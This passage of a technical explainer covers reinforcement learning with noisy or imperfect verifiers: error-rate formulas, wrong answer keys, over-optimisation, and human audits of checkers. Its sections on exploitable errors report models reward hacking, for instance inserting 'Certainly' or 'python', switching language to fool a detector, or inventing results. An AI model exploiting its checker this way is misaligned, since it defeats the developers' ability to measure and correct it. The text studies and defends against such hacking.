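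*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states the same relationship and its assumptions. The checker's error rates must be the same for every task and answer, and success or failure must be the only thing about an attempt that affects the checker's verdict.

An agent in training can break these assumptions by changing what it does. Suppose most of the 5% false positive rate comes from one kind of failure, in which the agent fills in a form but never submits it. This kind makes up a twentieth of all failures, and the checker passes it nine times in ten, so it earns 0.9 on average. A real success earns only 0.8 on average because the checker rejects a fifth of successes. Training will therefore favour leaving the form unsubmitted over finishing the task, even though a 5% false positive rate looks harmless.

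### When successes are rare

The same checker is much less useful to an agent that rarely succeeds. The table applies the 5% and 20% error rates to 10,000 attempts.

| Success rate | Rewarded successes | Rewarded failures | Share of rewarded attempts that succeeded | Strength of the signal, compared with an error-free checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% | 76% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% | 68% |
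| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% | 32% |

The last column applies to GRPO, which subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, show that after this adjustment the average gap between a success and a failure is

$$\frac{1-a-b}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

where q is the average reward from the first formula. When successes are rare, false positives add much more to the spread of rewards than successes do, so the gap shrinks relative to what an error-free checker would give.

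Even at a success rate of 1%, a success earns more on average than a failure, so learning should go in the right direction. But 86% of the attempts that training reinforces are failures, and if those failures have something in common, the agent will learn it. A developer can reduce this risk by starting from an agent that already succeeds fairly often, as the Playhouse team did with imitation.

### Training with random errors

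Rad and colleagues tested the formula by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. A program ran the tests, then randomly changed some of the verdicts. They measured each result on 594 other problems and averaged it over five training runs. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of those 594.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | 1 − a − b | Problems solved after training |
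|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The results match the formula closely. The model improved when 1 − a − b was positive, hardly changed when it was zero, and nearly stopped solving problems when it was negative. The formula for the gap also explains why false positives did more harm than false negatives in the two rows at 0.3. At the initial success rate, the gap is about 1.56 with false negatives and 0.68 with false positives.

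Rad and colleagues' theory also predicts that noisy training eventually reaches the same accuracy as clean training. The experiment can't confirm this, because it stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still less accurate.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found smaller losses. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with a reward equal to the share of three tests that a program passed. In their main experiment, they sometimes reversed all the test results for a group of attempts at the same problem. When they did this 20% of the time, the average score late in training was within one percentage point of the 89.0% from training without reversals. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so a loss is possible. The loss was about two points at 30%, and performance fell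 substantially at 40%.

Reversing a whole group is an unusually mild kind of error. It turns one update exactly backwards, so if it happens 10% of the time, nine updates in ten still go forwards and the average update keeps 80% of its strength. Errors in single attempts also change which attempts look better than the others. At the same 10% rate, the best scores were 89.1% with whole groups reversed, 86.4% with all the results of single attempts reversed and 85.4% with single test results reversed, compared with 90.0% without errors. Two of these settings had only two training runs each, but a second model showed a similar pattern.

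### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a and b can in principle correct the reward. Cai and colleagues shift and rescale it, as Sumyk and Kosovan did for computer use. They point out that GRPO's group adjustment cancels this correction, because subtracting the group average removes any shift and dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale. They therefore train on the corrected reward without the group adjustment. A second version of their method needs only the false negative rate.

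Both versions of the correction brought most models close to the results of clean training when 10% of failures were marked as successes and 20% of successes were marked as failures. But changing how the reward enters the algorithm also changes the size of the updates, which could explain some of the gain. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes the correction as effectively a change in the learning rate.

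Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depended on the answer's format. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers in every format, but rejected 5% of correct answers in standard formats and 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals. It always gave the same verdict to the same answer to the same problem. Even in the riskier formats, the two error rates (a + b) added up to only 65%, so the simple formula predicts slow improvement. Instead, training on the uncorrected reward lowered the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the two corrections, the score rose to 31.2% and 31.9%, respectively. The uncorrected reward evidently still contained useful information, so the failure may have come from unstable training rather than a misleading reward.

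### Wrong answer keys

Random errors tend to cancel out as an agent repeats a problem, but an error in the answer key misleads the agent every time. The checker then rejects every correct answer to that problem, so b equals 1. If the checker also accepts even one wrong answer that the agent sometimes gives, a + b exceeds 1 for that problem, however accurate the checker is on other problems.

Earlier work suggested that errors in answer keys do little harm. In one experiment, a model trained only on wrong keys scored within 5% of a model trained on correct ones. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) examined 20 of the supposedly wrong keys and found that eight were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and some keys expressed the right answer in a different form. After removing 16.4% of the data, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B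 on the remaining 12,769 wrong keys. Its accuracy was 8–10% lower than when it was trained on correct keys, and no better than when it was rewarded for putting the answer in a box.

Accuracy was 1.5% lower when 10% of the answer keys were wrong, and it fell further as that share rose. When half the keys were wrong, several modified training algorithms, including one of Cai and colleagues' corrections, did no better than ordinary GRPO.

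The wrong keys were answers the same model had given before, so they matched mistakes it tended to make. During training, the model earned 149% more reward on the wrong keys than on the correct ones, so a developer watching only the reward would have preferred the worse training run. The wrong keys resemble a model judge that makes the same mistakes as the agent, as Gemini might in SIMA 2.

People also make errors when they write reference answers, and an automatic reward that relies on those answers can repeat one annotator's mistake thousands of times. Zhu and Kang corrected 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset of questions that a model translates into database queries, and found that 372 had faulty human-written references. Across five models, training on the original references gave 5–12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

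### Errors that an agent can find

Egashira and colleagues studied reward errors that depend on what the agent writes. They trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, to solve arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Because a program could check every answer exactly, they could add specific errors to the reward and still measure true accuracy throughout.

| Planted error | Effect on true accuracy |
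|---|---|
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Rises later, to about the same level |
| Rejects all correct answers in English | Rises much later |
| Accepts answers close to the correct one | Rises, then stops below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Rises, then stops below the normal level |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

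False negatives mainly delayed learning, even when the checker initially rejected nearly every correct answer. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo inserted repetitive words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic. However, if a checker rejects every answer in one subject, the agent can't work around the error and learns nothing in that subject.

False positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers close to the correct one, the false positive rate rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every attempt then earned the full reward, so the reward no longer distinguished better attempts from worse ones within a group, and learning stopped. In the formula, the average reward is 1 for any value of p when a = 1 and b = 0.

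Accuracy stalled or collapsed depending on what else the agent did when it used the rewarded word. Answers that began with "Certainly" usually continued with sound arithmetic. With "python", the agent wrote something that looked like code and then invented a result, so the reward reinforced a bad method. In similar tests with other phrases, those that were common at the start and went with wrong answers led to collapse, while rare phrases that went with wrong answers tended to disappear before doing harm.

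The false positive rate at the start of training did not predict the outcome. The researchers halved the range of nearly correct answers that the checker accepted, limiting it to one side of the correct value. This checker gave fewer false positives at first but led to worse results, especially for OLMo, probably because it pushed the model to overestimate or underestimate.

These are small models on one kind of task, and the planted errors are simpler than a real judge's. But real judges have similar weaknesses. Cai and colleagues cite earlier findings that some model judges, including GPT-4o, accepted 35% to 66.8% of wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "Let's solve this problem step by step".

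### Over-optimisation

A scoring error too rare to notice in a sample can still dominate the results once an agent searches for high rewards. Suppose 10% of an agent's attempts succeed and score 1, 89.9% are ordinary failures that score 0, and the remaining 0.1% are failures that the judge mistakenly scores 1.2. The agent makes several attempts and submits the one with the highest score.

| Attempts to choose from | Average score from the judge | True success rate |
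|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.66 | 65% |
| 100 | 1.02 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 1.13 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 1.19 | 5% |

The score keeps rising, but true success peaks and then falls. This is over-optimisation, and Stiennon and colleagues saw it with their summaries in 2020. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of people, so that they could calculate a "true" score for any output, and trained smaller reward models to imitate it. When they selected the best of many outputs, the true score followed

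$$R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)$$

where d measures how far the selected outputs have moved from the original model's typical output, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The score rises while d is small, peaks at d = α/2β and then falls. Reinforcement learning gave a curve with the logarithm of d in place of the second d. The formula is useful as a description, but its constants depend on the reward model, so it doesn't tell a developer in advance where a new reward will peak.

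Plesner and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a newer model and a different kind of reward. They replaced the program that ran the tests with a language model that predicted whether each test would pass. With Qwen3 4B as the judge, the agent's actual score on new problems rose from 48.7% to 70.4% and then fell to 65.2%, while the judge's scores kept rising. With the larger Qwen3 30B-A3B, the actual score reached 87.1% and ended at 86.9%. Each judge was used in only one training run, and the judge's scores came from the training problems while the actual scores came from new ones. The pattern fits over-optimisation, but the study doesn't show which of the judge's mistakes the agent exploited.

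High average agreement with people doesn't rule this out. The judge in the example above is wrong about only one attempt in a thousand, so it agrees with a perfect human judge 99.9% of the time. Agreement measured on ordinary attempts is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on the unusual ones that training makes common. A learned reward is reliable only on behaviour similar to what its annotators saw. Egashira and colleagues cite a study in which mathematics checkers based on language models were more accurate than rule-based ones on fixed answers, but more open to reward hacking in training.

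### Labelled counterexamples before training

A developer can look for such errors before an agent finds them. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes an automatic reward for each office task and then tries to break it. In one example, a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92% when the source data give 78%. Checking that the file exists would miss this error, and a model judge might miss it too if the report is well presented. The system's check recalculates the rate from the data and records both numbers as evidence for its verdict.

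The system tests each reward on three kinds of labelled cases. Control cases should pass, such as a correct report. Error cases break one requirement, for instance through a changed cell in a spreadsheet. Boundary cases are near misses. When the reward gets a case wrong, the system proposes a repair and accepts it only if the repair

- fixes at least one of the new errors,
- keeps every verdict that was already right, and
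- leaves no test case without a verdict.

The reward then stays fixed while the agent works, so a higher score can't come from a change in the standard.

Feng and colleagues compared the resulting rewards with the graders of two benchmarks. Counting ties as agreement, the rewards agreed with the grader's ordering for 82.3% of pairs of attempts on 50 office tasks, and for 80.5% on 104 tasks in a second benchmark. The system may have had access to some of these attempts while building the rewards. Agents that used the rewards to revise and select their work passed 54.0% of the office tasks in all three runs, up from 45.0%, and 83.7% of those in the second benchmark, up from 78.4%.

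These results come from improving individual pieces of work, without training. Misordering roughly one pair in five may be acceptable when an agent revises a report once or twice, but an agent in training would be much more likely to find and exploit the errors. The labels for the test cases also came from language models. Feng and colleagues did not measure their accuracy, and the repair rule preserves wrong labels as firmly as right ones. People could supply the labels instead without much work, since each task needs only a limited set of cases. Neither people nor models would catch a requirement that nobody thought of, so a developer also needs to examine what the agent does.

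### A blind human audit

In a blind audit, people judge a random sample of the agent's attempts without knowing the checker's verdicts. The most important result is how many true failures the checker accepted. If its false positive rate is a, the chance of finding no false positive among n independent failures is $(1-a)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean audit at 95% confidence:

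$$a_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

| True failures examined, with no false positive | Upper bound on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 150 | 2.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Zhu and Kang used the same reasoning to check the language model that cleaned their answer keys. They found no errors in 100 cases and concluded that its error rate was at most 3%. If an audit finds errors, the bound is higher. For example, three false positives among 150 failures give an estimated false positive rate of 2%, with an upper bound of about 5%.

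The sample must contain 150 attempts that people judge to be failures. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time, auditors need to judge about 250 attempts. At five minutes per attempt and $50 an hour, this costs about $1,000. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, they need to judge about 1,500 attempts, which costs about $6,300.

A 2% bound on the false positive rate may not be low enough when successes are rare. If the agent succeeds 1% of the time and the checker rejects a fifth of successes, only 29% of rewarded attempts are real successes at that rate. Auditing a sample of rewarded attempts is more informative in that case because it measures this share directly.

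The calculation also assumes that the failures are independent and the auditors are right. Fifteen attempts at each of ten tasks provide less information than one attempt at each of 150 tasks, because attempts at the same task tend to fool the checker in the same way. If auditors miss half of the false positives, a clean audit of 150 failures only bounds the rate at 4%. Auditors therefore need enough time and access to evidence that the checker didn't use, since people and model judges can miss the same errors.

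### Repeating the audit

An audit's results apply only to the agent as it was when it produced the sample. In Egashira and colleagues' experiment with nearly correct answers, an audit at the start would have been badly out of date 50 steps later. A random sample can also miss a rare error. In the over-optimisation example, auditors would have to examine about 2,700 failures to have a 95% chance of seeing the kind that fools the judge. A much smaller sample is enough once training makes that kind of failure common.

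Small, frequent audits during training complement a large one beforehand. If a tenth of the agent's failures pass the checker, a random sample of 30 failures has a 96% chance of including at least one that passes. Auditors should also look at the attempts with the highest rewards, where exploits are most likely to appear, but keep these separate from the random sample so that they don't distort the estimated rate. A sudden rise in reward, or in how often a particular phrase or layout appears, is a good reason for an extra audit.

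If a developer uses the audit verdicts to retrain a reward model, it needs new ones for the next audit.

### Sending only some attempts to people

If an automatic checker does most of the judging, people can also correct the reward during training, but someone has to decide which attempts they should see. Cai and colleagues tested a version of this with two automatic judges for mathematics answers. A rule-based checker judged every answer, and a small language model re-examined the ones the checker had rejected. The table gives average scores on six benchmarks.

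| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Language model judges all answers | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Rules, with rejected answers re-examined | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
| Rules, with an estimated false negative rate used to correct training | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

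Re-examining rejected answers improved the average for only one of the four models. A likely reason is that it removes false negatives but adds false positives. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the rules accept 80 of these and 9 wrong ones. If the language model judge then accepts 80% of the rejected correct answers and 5% of the rejected wrong ones, it adds 16 correct answers and about 45 wrong ones. The share of rewarded answers that are correct falls from 90% to 64%. Using that judge only to estimate the false negative rate worked better.

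Since false positives do more lasting harm, human time is usually better spent judging the attempts that the checker accepts. The next table shows how much judging this would save at the earlier error rates of 5% and 20%.

| Agent's success rate | Attempts people must judge | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.75% | 94% |
| 10% | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 42.5% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 65% | 35% |

The saving in judging time is greatest when successes are rare, which is also when false positives matter most. Suppose the success rate is 1%, and people reject nine in ten false positives and one in ten real successes. The share of rewarded attempts that succeeded then rises from 14% to 59%. In the run with 2,048 attempts per step, people would spend about 10 hours judging attempts at each step instead of 170. That is still slow, and the work grows as the agent improves.

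This saving is calculated, but two others have been measured. The method in *RLTHF* needed only 6–7% of the human annotations, though people corrected preference labels before training rather than judging attempts during it. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty checker with the correct one on some training steps. Using the correct checker on one step in ten overcame most of the harm from errors that had made accuracy stall. For the error that caused collapse, one step in ten only delayed the collapse, and preventing it required the correct checker on every second step.

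In most cases the agent kept using the trick that fooled the faulty checker, but it also learned to answer correctly. This was because the faulty checker then rewarded every attempt, so only the correct checker's rewards differed between right and wrong answers. The correct checker was also a program that made no errors. People would make mistakes, and nobody has shown that having them judge one step in ten would be enough.

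A developer could reduce human annotation further by sending people only the attempts on which two model judges disagree, or to which one judge gives a middling score. This catches ambiguous attempts but misses mistakes that both judges make, and an agent that has learned to exploit a judge will usually get a high score from it. People therefore also have to check a random sample of the attempts with clear verdicts.
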